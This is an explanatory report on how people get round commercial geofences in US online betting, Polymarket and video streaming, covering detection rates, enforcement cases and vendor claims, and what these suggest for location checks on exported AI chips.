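# How users defeat commercial geofencing and what that predicts for controls on AI chips

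## What a geofence checks and what a chip control would check

A geofence is a rule limiting where people may use a service or device, together with the checks that enforce it. Online bookmakers use geofences because gambling law changes at state and national borders. Streaming services use them because they license films country by country, and financial firms use them because sanctions forbid them to serve some countries. Many people outside the permitted places want the service anyway. In *Internet Location Verification*, a doctoral thesis in computer engineering, Abdou (2015) defined evasion as deliberately causing a location check "to fail or to return an incorrect location". Abdou also criticized most research on locating internet users for pursuing accuracy and overlooking users with a reason to cheat.

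The same problem now arises for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. US export controls forbid companies to send advanced AI chips to certain destinations without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said exporters can ship to some countries, cannot ship to others, and sometimes need a licence that BIS does not issue. Burga, who favours location checks, said that once a chip has left port there is "really no way to locate it", and that in-person inspections hardly happen. The licence records the approved destination but does not show whether the chip was later resold or trucked across a border. Moving an exported chip to a place or user for which the export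 was not authorised is called diversion. A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks.

### The signals and who controls them

A geofence can use five kinds of evidence. They differ in precision and even more in who controls them. A device's owner can falsify whatever the device reports.

The weakest and cheapest location check uses the IP address, the number that every internet connection carries so that replies can be sent back. The operator of the geofence looks the address up in a database that maps blocks of addresses to places. Vendors such as MaxMind, IP2Location, DB-IP and IPinfo compile these databases from registry records, routing data and geofeeds, which are files where the holder of a block publishes the locations of its addresses. A user cannot edit any of this but can switch to a different address with a VPN, which routes traffic through a server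 elsewhere. Sites then see the server's address, and the lookup returns the server's location instead of the user's.

The location is also sometimes wrong, because address holders can declare any location they like. In *Geoflaw*, Gasser and Beverly (2026) collected more than 5,000 geofeeds covering 1.6 million blocks of addresses and found that none carried the cryptographic signature the geofeed standard provides for. A signature would only prove who wrote the file, not that its contents are true. About 3,800 blocks appeared in several geofeeds with conflicting locations, and in a quarter of these conflicts none of the files had authority under the standard's rules.

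VPN companies make use of this freedom. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, a company post updated in April 2026, connected to 20 VPN services and timed their servers' replies. In 17 of the 20, some traffic came out in a different country from the one advertised. Five services offered a "Bahamas" location, and all five ran it from the United States, on servers that answered measuring stations in Miami or New York in under half a millisecond. A reply that fast cannot have travelled more than about 50 kilometres each way. Of roughly 150,000 VPN addresses, widely used databases put about 8,000 in the wrong country. All three authors work for IPinfo, which sells a database built on this kind of timing, so the post also promotes its product, but the Bahamas result is still hard to dispute.

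How often the databases are wrong depends mostly on whose addresses one looks up. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech study, checked four databases against 37,302 observations at known locations in 175 countries, taken from schools and from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. The study first removed addresses that appeared at more than one site, to exclude VPNs, so its figures describe connections that don't disguise their location. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) counted an entry as wrong when a reply from the address came back too fast to have come from the listed place. This method gives a minimum error rate, because an entry can be wrong even when the reply is slow. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) looked up public test servers that network and hosting companies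 run at advertised locations.

| Study | Addresses looked up | Share in the wrong country |
|---|---|---|
| Nabi and colleagues | Schools and RIPE Atlas devices | Under 1% in all four databases |
| Marques and Gasser | Everything RIPE Atlas measured on 30 June 2026, including routers and servers | At least 1.3% to 6.4% for IPv4, the older address system; at least 11% to 19% for IPv6, the newer one |
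| Leung and Gasser | Public test servers | IPv4: 4% for IPinfo, 35% to 44% for its rivals. IPv6: 31% for IPinfo, 40% to 48% for its rivals |

Marques, Leung and Gasser all work for IPinfo, and IPinfo's database ranks first in both of their country comparisons. The Virginia Tech team, which had no product to sell, found smaller differences between the databases. On fixed lines, IP2Location had the smallest median error, 3 kilometres, compared with 8 for IPinfo and 13 to 16 for the other two. On mobile networks, all four had median errors of 179 to 207 kilometres, too large to determine which side of a state line a gambler is on.

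A streaming service's country lookup is nearly always right for customers at home, unless they interfere with it. AI chips sit in data centres, whose IP addresses are among the kinds that geolocation databases locate least accurately. An IP address lookup would therefore be a poor way to find a chip even if its owner were not trying to hide it.

The next check compares the address with lists of known VPN and proxy servers. The list vendors gather the evidence themselves, from scans, abuse reports and captured traffic, so evaders cannot alter it, but they can choose which address to appear from. *SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025), a Fujitsu Research paper, cites the list vendors in putting the accuracy of such methods at up to 95 to 99%, but adds that a list will "essentially always get a false negative" against new and little-known VPN servers.

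Residential proxies make the lists even harder to maintain, because they relay traffic through a household's internet address and so make it look like an ordinary customer's. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bright Data, the largest seller, has over 72 million home addresses in 195 countries. Some belong to people who installed a free weather app or game, often without realising that it contained relay software. A service that blocks such an address also blocks the household.

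A phone or laptop can also work out its own position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks or cell towers and report it. This is far more precise than an address lookup, and can show which side of a state border a user is on or whether they are inside a casino. However, the user fully controls what the device reports. Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) pointed out in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* that a website normally trusts whatever coordinates the browser sends, and that free browser extensions let users choose any location.

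Operators who rely on the device's position therefore look for signs that somebody has tampered with the device or is controlling it remotely. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board requires online gambling operators to detect and block proxies, fake-location apps, virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) and remote desktop programs. Virginia's betting rule, *Geolocation systems* in the Virginia Administrative Code, adds rootkits (programs that hide deep in an operating system) and requires operators to review their checks at least every 90 days. Virginia presumably requires these regular reviews because the operator writes the detection software but it runs on the user's machine, and a user with full control of the machine can interfere with what it reports.

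Delay is the strongest signal of location because it is limited by the speed of light, which is about 204 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted computer sends a message and the answer comes back after *t* milliseconds, the machine that answered is at most 204 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away, so a 5-millisecond reply puts it within 510 kilometres. The machine's owner can make it look further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look closer by speeding up the light.

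Locating a machine by ping times has two weaknesses. First, the ordinary ping, the internet's standard echo message, does not protect the timing from tampering. Abdou showed that a cheat who can both lengthen and shorten the apparent delays can make the measurement give a false location of their choice. The usual defense is a cryptographic challenge, a message containing something the machine cannot predict and so cannot answer early. Second, a ping to a VPN address measures the delay to the VPN server, not to the person behind it.

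Schwartz and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the delay of the user's whole connection with the delay to landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations near the user's visible IP address. A much longer delay on the user's connection suggests that the user is connecting through that address from somewhere else. In their tests, the method detected 94% of VPN connections, excluding cases where the measurement was inconclusive. It started to work only when the user and the VPN server were at least 500 kilometres apart. They could test only 17,300 of about 42,000 non-VPN addresses because the rest had no landmark within 200 kilometres. The method also produced false alarms because home connections were slower than the business connections that many landmarks use.

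Abdou and van Oorschot got better results in an easier setting. Three trusted servers pass time-stamped messages through the user's browser and use the delays to estimate whether the user is inside the triangle the servers form. In tests with 77 machines in North America and 34 triangles, the method wrongly accepted 1.0% and wrongly rejected 2.0%, excluding machines just inside a triangle's edge. The machines outside the triangles were not trying to cheat.

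A control on chips would have fewer of these signals to work with. There is no browser or customer account, and the chip's owner also controls the building, the network and what any satellite antenna can receive. The leading proposal is to time the chip's replies to landmark servers. To confirm which chip is replying, designers propose attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Enforcement would also differ, because a bookmaker can refuse the next bet, while an exporter has already handed over the chip. Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification only reports where a chip is, and that building a chip that shuts down outside its permitted area is much more contentious, because someone other than the intended authority might learn to trigger the shutdown.

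### Four ways round a geofence

Location spoofing means making a device or connection appear to be somewhere it is not, and it covers the first two of the four types of evasion.

- Disguising the connection. The evader goes through a VPN or a residential proxy, and the service looks up the relay's address. Lists of known relays can catch this, and so sometimes can delay.
- Falsifying the device's position. The evader feeds false coordinates to the app or browser, often from a simulated device. Tamper checks are the main defence, along with any mismatch between the coordinates and the address.
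- Leaving a device in the permitted place and operating it from afar. In a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps computers at a permitted address and people elsewhere work them remotely. The address, the coordinates and the delay to the device are all genuine, so only signs of remote operation give it away. A chip in a permitted data centre that a customer abroad uses over the internet raises the same difficulty, whether or not the arrangement is lawful.
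- Getting help from an insider. Someone inside the checking or the checked organisation helps the evaders or ignores them. No signal catches this, because the person who reads the signals is part of the scheme.

These combine easily. Stronger checks on the signals also tend to push people down the list, towards methods that need accomplices and cost more.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

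The detection rate of a check is the share of all evasion attempts, noticed or not, that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users or devices that it flags. If *E* evaders and *L* legitimate users try to connect, and the check stops *C* of the evaders and *F* of the legitimate users, the detection rate is *C*/*E* and the false-positive rate is *F*/*L*. The operator's log records only the sum *C* + *F*.

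Companies like to publish the total number of attempts they flagged. GeoComply, which sells location checks to gambling operators, reported in an undated marketing paper that it had detected 15 million attempted transactions with disguised IP addresses in six months. A check that caught 15 million of 15.1 million attempts could produce that figure, but so could one that missed nine in ten of 150 million. The total could also include a few million attempts by honest customers who had left a work VPN on. And because it counts attempts rather than people, one persistent customer may account for forty of them.

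Even a good check can produce mostly false alarms when evaders are rare. If a check detects 99% of evaders and wrongly flags 2% of honest users, and one connection in a hundred comes from an evader, then out of 10,000 connections it blocks 99 from evaders and 198 from honest users. Two-thirds of the blocked connections are honest. Operators can change the balance between missed evaders and false alarms by moving the threshold, and they do so according to what they fear. Schwartz and colleagues were concerned about hackers, so they set their threshold to miss as few VPNs as possible. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), which looks for single addresses with very many users behind them, accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

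Measuring a detection rate requires knowing, independently of the check, which cases are evasions, so researchers usually stage the evasion themselves. The measured rate then applies only to the kind of evasion they staged. Ali and colleagues tested a well-regarded method for spotting residential proxies, which looks for a gap between the delay to the household's device and the delay to the real user behind it. The method caught 99% of the proxy connections, but only 8% when the researchers had the proxy change the timing of its traffic. They had not seen commercial proxy networks use such tricks, and thought this was probably because internet providers had not yet tried very hard to stop those networks.

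## Online gambling in the United States

Licensed online gambling in the United States probably has the strongest geofence that any industry uses on ordinary customers. State law requires bettors to be physically inside the state when they bet, wherever they live. An operator that accepts bets from outside the state risks fines and, if it continues, losing its licence. Players install software that inspects their phone or computer because no licensed site will take their bets without it.

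New Jersey opened its internet gambling market in November 2013 and considers itself a national model. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *General requirements for Internet and mobile gaming* require the gambling system to locate the player at log-in, and then as often as the operator's approved plan specifies. If the player is in an unauthorised place, the system must refuse bets until the player returns to a permitted one. Gambling on mobile devices inside a casino hotel is a separate category with a much tighter boundary, which includes the swimming pool but not the parking garage. Sites must forbid customers to lend out their accounts, and must warn them that betting from outside the state is a federal offence. An independent assessor examines the system's security every year and reports to the regulator. Pennsylvania's and Virginia's rules focus more on tampering and list the kinds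 of software operators must detect.

### One check, from log-in to approval

Many operators buy the location check from GeoComply, which worked with gambling operators in 48 states in 2023 and handled all of New York's online sports betting. The company also sells VPN detection to broadcasters and has made a proposal for AI chips. In *Testimony of John A. Pappas* (2023), its head of public affairs described the check to a Vermont House committee. Vermont had no legal online betting at the time, and GeoComply hoped to sell its checks there if the state legalized it.

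When a player logs in, the software gathers the device's satellite position, the Wi-Fi networks and cell towers around it, Bluetooth signals and the IP address. A cheat has to make all of these sources agree. For example, a phone that reports a position in Newark looks suspicious if the Wi-Fi networks around it are in Philadelphia. The software also looks for everything on Pennsylvania's list, and for VPNs and developer tools. GeoComply runs over 350 analytical checks on each request, then approves or denies it. If it approves, the operator can take the bet.

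Pappas did not break the 350 tests down by type, and their number is a poor guide to how hard the software is to fool, since many could detect the same trick. The work of keeping the software current probably matters more. GeoComply employs full-time teams in several countries to follow new spoofing tools and adjust the software to catch them.

The check repeats during the session, more often when the player is near a border. In New York this applies to most customers, because over 80% of the state's online betting traffic came from within 10 miles of the state line. An IP lookup alone would be far too coarse there.

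GeoComply's slides for the same hearing, *Vermont Players Seek Out Legal Sports Betting* (2023), advertise a pass rate above 98%, which means the software refuses fewer than 2% of location checks. This matters to operators because they lose business whenever the software turns away an honest customer. If nearly all the traffic is honest, the false-positive rate (the share of honest checks wrongly refused) cannot be much more than 2%.

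The pass rate does not measure how many spoofers the software catches. A spoofer whom the software misses counts as a pass, so every miss raises the rate, and a check that approved everybody would score 100%. GeoComply's volume figures are also imprecise. Pappas told the committee that the company processes "upwards of 40 million" location transactions a day, while the slides give 28 million a day and 10 billion a year, which comes to about 27 million a day. Pappas may have meant a busy day rather than an average one.

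### What the counts of blocked attempts record

GeoComply also shows legislators how many people in their state have tried to bet. It has done this for Vermont, North Dakota (*North Dakota Sports Betting Data*, 2023) and Alaska, where it reported a 60% rise in betting accounts over the previous year (GeoComply, 2025). In each state, the company counted devices that its software blocked from betting at licensed sportsbooks in other states.

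| State | Period | Blocked checks | Accounts | Checks per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | September 2022 to February 2023 | about 139,000 | over 16,800 | about 8 |
| North Dakota | September 2022 to February 2023 | about 35,000 | over 5,300 | about 7 |
| Alaska | January 2024 to May 2025 | 126,933 | 20,313 | about 6 |

These figures mostly count people whom the software blocked at their true location, rather than cheats it caught. GeoComply assigned the devices to Alaska because they appeared to be there. Someone in Alaska who successfully posed as a bettor in New York would appear in the New York figures as an ordinary pass. The software runs when a customer registers, logs in or places a bet, so each account has several checks. Some of the customers were presumably visitors who had opened their accounts legally at home, and the Alaska slides also map attempts from ships. GeoComply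 labelled the Alaska data "representative, not definitive".

The figures do show demand, which a company hoping for legalisation would want legislators to see. GeoComply also recorded 305 cases in which a player tried to use a New York sportsbook from Vermont, then travelled into New York and logged in successfully. In these cases the geofence worked as the law intended, but even if each involved a different player, those players make up under 2% of the Vermont accounts. The others may have given up, found a site that did not restrict players by location, or returned and hidden their location more effectively.

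### How New Jersey's failures came to light

There are few cases of somebody getting past the geofencing, and the best documented are in New Jersey. In March 2019 the state ordered Vinh Dao, a Californian, to give up more than $90,000 from online accounts Dao had funded and gambled with from outside New Jersey. It appeared to be the largest case of its kind since online betting began there. According to an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews, the accounts were with sites affiliated with the Borgata casino and Caesars and held nearly $93,000. The state let Dao keep $2,500 for cooperating and settling.

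The case dated back to February 2014, three months after the market opened, when operators were still adjusting their location technology. It was unclear how Dao got past it, and regulators did not answer the AP's questions. The AP also did not report how the play was discovered. The dates suggest that somebody noticed early and the settlement then took five years, though February 2014 may only be when the play began. New Jersey announced five other, smaller forfeitures that week, all involving players who were under 21 or had put themselves on a gambling exclusion list.

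In the same story, technology executives claimed that users cannot trick cell-tower data. That may be true of a phone, but cell-tower data would not help with a laptop that has no cellular connection. New Jersey also said that it detects and turns away most of the many daily attempts to gamble from outside the state. The state could not know that without also counting the attempts that succeed.

In the other well-known case, which involved much less money, a player in Nevada lost $29 on the Hard Rock casino's New Jersey site, and New Jersey fined the site's supplier, Gaming Innovation Group of Malta, $25,000. NBC Philadelphia reported that the player had inspected the site's code in the browser and changed the data that gave their location. The site had in effect relied on the player's own computer to establish location, and the regulator faulted the company for not making sure that its server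 made the final check on whether a player was in New Jersey.

A geolocation company found this flaw on 4 July 2018 while testing the system at Hard Rock's request. Hard Rock's players lost access while the supplier put in a fix, which was ready the next day. Gaming Innovation called the flaw a "one-off" and said it had happened in the company's first week in New Jersey. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported the fine on 9 May 2019, ten months after the fix.

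New Jersey also fined another supplier, GAN, over Betfair's Android app. Gaming Intelligence reported that software GAN had activated in the app let six people play casino games from outside the state. Players in both suppliers' cases didn't have to imitate a full set of New Jersey signals, because the programs around the location check were faulty. Running several hundred location tests doesn't keep players out if the site ignores the result or accepts what the browser reports without verifying it.

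A more recent case came to light when Bill Simmons, founder of the sports site The Ringer, said on his podcast that he had given his sportsbook login to his daughter's boyfriend. FanDuel then voided the bets (Tupikova, 2026, *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting*). Location checks are badly suited to catching this because they establish where a device is, not who is holding it, so a bettor outside the state can bet through a willing friend inside it without spoofing.

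Outside testers found the Hard Rock flaw, and Simmons gave himself away. Cases discovered in these ways cannot show how often the geofence detects spoofing. No public study has tested licensed American sportsbooks with a large number of bets from spoofed locations and counted how many got through. The argument that this geofence is strong therefore rests on its design and on the incentives of the companies that run it.

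### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have been active in the past two years, but mostly on matters other than geofencing. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission lists penalties from May 2025 of $20,000 for FanDuel and $10,000 for Fanatics, both for offering bets outside the approved catalogue, and $10,000 for Penn Sports Interactive over advertising. *Massachusetts Regulator Issues Eight Fines Totaling More Than $80,000* (Dorson, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the commission fined five operators a total of $80,500 for eight violations, including four involving bets on individual college players and two involving a Russian fighter.

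In September 2026, North Carolina settled two cases that the companies had reported themselves. It fined Underdog $175,000 for letting 38 people under 21 open accounts, and bet365 paid $75,000 over a push notification and the state's self-exclusion rules (Tupikova, *North Carolina Fines Underdog $175,000 Over 38 Underage Accounts*, 2026). The closest case to evasion is in Pennsylvania, which fined BetMGM $100,000 for failing to prevent identity fraud and the misuse of accounts (MyChesCo, *Pa. Fines BetMGM $100K, Bans 16 From Gambling Lists*). That fine was not for a location failure, but an account in someone else's name is useful to an evader.

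The absence of location cases could mean that failures have become rare since 2019 or that they are hard to detect. Anyone who opens the app can notice a forbidden bet on a college player, but a successful spoofer's log entry looks like any other approved customer's.

### Bettors who go elsewhere

A bettor turned away by a licensed site can still gamble on an unlicensed one. Licensed sites' records do not measure this displacement. Pappas told the Vermont committee that GeoComply could not track "the tens of thousands of times" Vermonters had bet on illegal offshore sites, so that figure did not come from its tracking data. The North Dakota slides reproduce examples of illegal gambling sites marketing themselves to residents, so such sites were available. It is much less clear from this evidence how many Americans used them, and GeoComply had a commercial reason to stress the problem.

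Britain has better data. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* used web traffic data from Similarweb to estimate visits to illegal sites. Similarweb can assign a visitor who uses a VPN to the wrong country, so the Commission used a survey to estimate how many visits were missing from the data. Of the respondents who said they knowingly used unlicensed sites, 26% used a VPN all the time or specifically for gambling. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 19% to 34%.

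If a share *v* of visits is hidden, the true total is 1 ÷ (1 − *v*) times the visible one, or about 1.5 times at 34%. The Commission accordingly raised its traffic estimates by between 24% and 51%. This treats a share of people as a share of visits, and the two would differ if VPN users gamble more often than others. The Commission also cited a 2023 French survey of more than 11,000 adults, in which 35% of those who had gambled illegally online said they used a VPN to do it. France restricts legal online gambling much more than Britain does, which may explain the higher figure.

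About three quarters of the British group did not habitually use a VPN to reach unlicensed sites. They probably had no need to, since unlicensed sites have little reason to turn customers away. Some of the VPN users may have been reaching foreign-licensed sites that blocked British visitors, and others simply leave their VPN on. Britain differs from a state like Vermont in 2023, because British gamblers had legal sites at home and still chose illegal ones. In both places, though, switching to an unlicensed site takes much less skill than deceiving a licensed one. A strong geofence may therefore have few successful spoofers partly because the people it blocks have easier options.

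### Polymarket's block on Americans

Polymarket is a popular gambling-like service with a weak geofence. Its users trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, such as a team winning or a candidate losing, which makes it a prediction market. In a January 2022 settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, it agreed to pay a penalty and block Americans from trading. The company moved its business offshore.

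Polymarket's main site blocks users in the United States by IP address, which a VPN can defeat. Its terms of service forbid VPNs, but *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, AP, 2026) reported that Americans "have regularly found ways around the prohibition".

Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, made the first major public estimate of how much of the trading on Polymarket's offshore platform comes from people in the United States. According to WIRED's *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket's Banned Offshore Platform* (2026), he put their share at about 30% of trading volume, or between $10.6 billion and $26.7 billion, from May 2025 to the end of April 2026. In sports markets the share was roughly half. Crane could not see where traders were, so he inferred it from when they traded and which markets they chose, assuming that Americans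 trade at American hours and care more about American sports. This method would count a Canadian basketball fan as American and miss an American who traded on foreign politics at four in the morning.

The top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, so the estimate is uncertain. The Coalition for Prediction Markets, a lobbying group, commissioned and paid for the study. The group's members include Polymarket's competitors Kalshi, Coinbase and Crypto.com, but not Polymarket. Crane kept editorial control. Charles Martineau, a finance professor at the University of Toronto Scarborough who has studied trading on Polymarket, called the method imperfect but the estimate reasonable.

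Allium, which sells data on cryptocurrency transactions, analysed traders' wallets, the accounts that hold their cryptocurrency. In *US-linked wallets are the biggest political crowd on Polymarket despite being geoblocked*, Denk and Shehdula found that Americans were by far the largest national group in political markets over the past year. Allium put their political bets at roughly $571 million, but it could tie only about 6% of traders to any country. Americans might be easier to identify than others, which would exaggerate their lead. If the $571 million covers only the wallets that Allium could place, the real sum is larger. The two studies use different evidence and have different weaknesses, but both found many Americans on Polymarket despite the geoblock.

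For scale, Pew Research Center put bets at legal American sportsbooks at around $14 billion a month in 2025, which at that rate is about $168 billion a year. Crane's annual range is 6% to 16% of that total. The comparison is rough because traders can buy and sell the same contract many times, and each trade adds to the volume.

Polymarket had little reason to block Americans strictly, because they brought it business and it had no state licence to lose. Individual users also had little to fear, because as of late 2025 enforcement had focused on operators and left ordinary users alone, according to Allium's *Is Polymarket Legal in the US?*. NPR (2026) reported that the Justice Department had dropped its investigation of Polymarket within months of President Trump's second inauguration, while the ban on the main site stayed in force.

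Polymarket's best-known American user is Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier stationed in North Carolina. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged him with making more than $400,000 from classified information about the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* lists charges of misusing government information, theft, fraud and an unlawful money transaction, but none for evading the geofence. AM 590 The Answer's *US soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* reports that Polymarket said it had spotted the trading itself and alerted the authorities. So the company could identify a suspicious trader whom its location block had let in.

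Americans now have a legal way to use Polymarket. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company was opening a waiting list for a licensed American app, starting with sports betting. By April 2026 the app handled about $1.6 billion in trades a month, compared with about $9 billion on the offshore site. The legal app evidently had not drawn all users away from the illegal site, though the app was only a few months old.

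Licensed exchanges such as this one have also become a way around state gambling borders, because they offer sports contracts under federal law in states that object to them. The CFTC supports the exchanges and sued Utah on 28 October 2026 to stop the state from enforcing its ban. On 5 November it told registered exchanges to end state-by-state blocks within 30 days or explain why they could not (Halvorsen, 2026, *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight*). Courts in Nevada and Massachusetts had already considered earlier disputes, but the CFTC's interpretation does not mention state courts (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*). An exchange that blocks customers in Utah may therefore be complying with the state while defying its federal regulator, however well its location check works.

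## Streaming services and VPNs

Streaming services check location much as Polymarket does, by looking up the customer's IP address. They have no equivalent of the inspection software that betting operators make players install, and their check has to work on televisions as well as phones. In 2004 a representative of Akamai, which sells address lookups, said the technique was meant for the 99% of people who are "just at home surfing", not for anyone trying to evade it. Lobato's *The Proxy Wars*, a history of Netflix's dealings with its VPN users, includes the remark, which still describes the standard fairly well.

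### Why services tolerated evasion

Studios and sports leagues sell rights country by country, and their contracts require streaming services to block viewers elsewhere. Viewers evade the block to get a bigger catalogue or a lower price. GeoComply's *Protect Your Content from the Residential IP Address Threat* gives the example of the NBA's League Pass, which cost $199.99 a year in the United States and 1,500 rupees, about $19, in India.

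People who evade geofencing are often paying customers, though. Between 2010 and 2015, according to Lobato, several hundred thousand Australians used a VPN and a made-up American address to subscribe to Netflix's US service. Netflix preferred not to discuss these subscribers, who paid every month and raised the American subscriber count that investors watched. The studios bore the cost, because a British or Canadian channel will pay less for exclusive rights if its audience can watch the same programme through American Netflix. In a leaked memo from December 2013, Sony complained that Netflix "can and should do a much better job geofiltering".

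GeoComply described the same conflict in *Hijacked Residential IPs* (2021), a marketing paper for its VPN detection. A broadcaster that bought cheap rights for New Zealand gains when viewers from larger English-speaking markets subscribe, while the broadcasters that paid far more for those markets lose. The paper says services commonly make the mistake of buying a geofencing product to satisfy their contract and never connecting it, but it doesn't say how many do this. In a 2017 GeoComply press release, a security tester reported growing demand from rights owners and detection vendors for tests of whether the blocks worked, which suggests that rights owners suspected some did not.

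European copyright law does not require a perfect block either. In July 2026, in a dispute over Anne Frank's writings, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a website may publish a work in a country where copyright has expired, even if another member state still protects it. The website must use an "effective" technological measure to keep out visitors from that state (*Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking*, 2026). A commentary on the judgment, *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention*, concludes that a geofence can meet this test even though users can get round it with VPNs. Studios can still demand more in their contracts.

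Viewers risk very little by using a VPN. If it fails, they usually get an error message, according to *Why are streaming services getting better at detecting VPNs?* from TechRadar, which also publishes VPN recommendations. By contrast, New Jersey took more than $90,000 from a gambler who played from California. Netflix softened its response in 2020. Since then, VPN users have been able to watch Netflix's own productions and have lost access only to licensed titles, according to a TorrentFreak report that Slashdot reproduced.

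### From address lists to household addresses

Netflix began blocking VPNs in earnest in January 2016, the same month it launched in most of the world. It compiled a database of IP addresses it associated with VPNs and blocked them all. For a few weeks little changed, and VPN users gloated online. By the end of February most of them were seeing an error message, and Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Netflix Is Now Successfully Blocking People From Bypassing Region Settings* that Netflix appeared to have blocked every VPN and "unblocker".

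Lobato and a colleague tested "smart DNS" services that year and found that most could still reach the American catalogue, though not reliably. These services send only the traffic for blocked sites through a proxy in the permitted country. VPN companies later adopted a similar arrangement. *Holes in the Geofence* (Fainchtein, Aviv and colleagues, 2020) examined the privacy flaws of smart DNS services.

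PayPal put pressure on the sellers as well. Fortune (2016) reported that it had stopped processing payments for UnoTelly, a Canadian unblocking service.

Lobato judged the crackdown "more or less effective", mainly because many people decided that evasion had become too much trouble. But Netflix had also just opened in many of the countries where people had needed a VPN to watch it at all. So evasion may have declined partly because fewer people needed a VPN, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

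VPN companies responded by acquiring more addresses and changing them more often. One, TorGuard, offered customers an address of their own in over 55 countries, so that other users' activity could not get it blocklisted. GeoComply said in 2021 that it updated its list several times a day because a daily update was too slow. Customers of GeoGuard, its VPN detection product, could also choose to treat every address at hosting companies known to work closely with VPN firms as a VPN.

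Providers then turned to residential proxies, which use household addresses instead of those of hosting companies. By 2021 GeoComply had identified at least six VPN and proxy providers doing this. It argued that because household bandwidth is expensive, a provider would use a household address to get the viewer past the website's check, then switch to a cheap data-centre address for the video. It said a second check at the servers that deliver the video would catch the switch. The advice to keep checking is sound, since Buchet, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass*, showed that users can sidestep a check made only at the start of a session. However, researchers at the University of Twente have found household addresses carrying video too.

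### Blocking households

In August 2021, Netflix began blocking residential IP addresses that it linked to VPNs. TechSpot's *Netflix combats VPN region bypassing by blocking some residential IP addresses* reported that customers who had never used a VPN could see only Netflix's own productions, and that some could not watch anything. WeVPN, a VPN seller whose addresses Netflix had just blocked, claimed that this affected "hundreds of thousands" of honest subscribers. Techdirt's *Netflix's Ramped Up War On VPNs Comes With Collateral Damage* noted that TorrentFreak, which first published the claim, could not verify it.

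Internet providers did see the effects. In *The great Netflix vpn debacle!* (Hammett, 2021), a thread on a mailing list for network operators, one operator wrote that several subscribers had called because they could not reach Netflix. Another contributor blamed the shortage of IPv4 addresses. Small providers often put many customers behind one address, so a single household that hosts a proxy, perhaps unknowingly, can get everyone who shares its address blocked.

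It happened again in June 2024, when a provider wrote to a European operators' mailing list that its customers could not stream from Amazon or Disney+, and possibly not from Netflix. The message, titled *IP Range Flagged as VPN/Proxy by Amazon Prime Video/Disney+/Netflix*, concerned a block of 1,024 addresses. The provider had confirmed that its network had no VPN or proxy services and suspected an error in somebody's blocklist.

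GeoComply started to block household addresses in July 2022. It told TorrentFreak (*GeoComply Expands VPN 'Piracy' Detection By Blocking Residential IP-Addresses*) that GeoGuard could distinguish a VPN user from the household whose address the VPN was borrowing. GeoComply did not explain how, but GeoGuard may detect the extra delay between the household's device and the real user. Barnes and Tamayo's 2026 student paper, *Residential Proxy Detection*, reports a median gap of about 4 milliseconds on direct connections and 246 to 265 milliseconds on connections through IPRoyal, a commercial proxy seller. A service could use that difference to block the proxied viewer without blocking the household, at least until proxy sellers disguise their timing. When Barnes and Tamayo disguised the timing on their own relay, about 70% of the proxied connections escaped detection.

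### The Twente study and the GeoGuard audit

The best evidence on how VPN firms get past geofencing comes from a University of Twente paper, *Investigating the Geo-Unblocking Capabilities of Commercial VPN Providers*. Khan, Sperotto and colleagues noticed that Netflix's video servers include in their replies the address a request came from. The team sent requests through VPNs and recorded the address Netflix saw, which could differ from the VPN server's. They did this in several regions and presented results for CyberGhost, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and PrivateVPN.

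Khan and colleagues told a conference on botnets that in about eight months they had collected 214,993 IPv4 addresses and 1,925,327 IPv6 addresses from more than 2,000 networks. On average, they found nearly 900 previously unseen IPv4 addresses a day. The VPN firms probably had more, since the team saw only the addresses that its own requests used. The IPv6 figure is harder to interpret, because one household can have an enormous number of IPv6 addresses and its devices may change them daily.

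Many of the addresses belonged to residential proxies, and the researchers did not know how the VPN firms had obtained them. Fast turnover seems to be normal for proxy services. An earlier study of five Chinese services, which Barnes and Tamayo summarise, found that 91% of the household addresses stayed in use for less than ten days.

These results are hard to reconcile with GeoComply's advertising. In September 2025 GeoComply (2025) announced that GeoGuard had detected 99.1% of VPNs, with a false-positive rate of 0%, in a test by Kingsmead Security, a British consultancy that advises the film and television industry. GeoComply did not say how many connections were tested or who paid for the test, but it probably paid itself, since vendors do commission such work. Two weeks before GeoComply's announcement, a competitor, Digital Element (2025), had announced that Kingsmead found Digital Element's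 product 98% accurate at identifying VPNs. GeoComply's product page for *GeoGuard* advertises a different figure, 97.9%.

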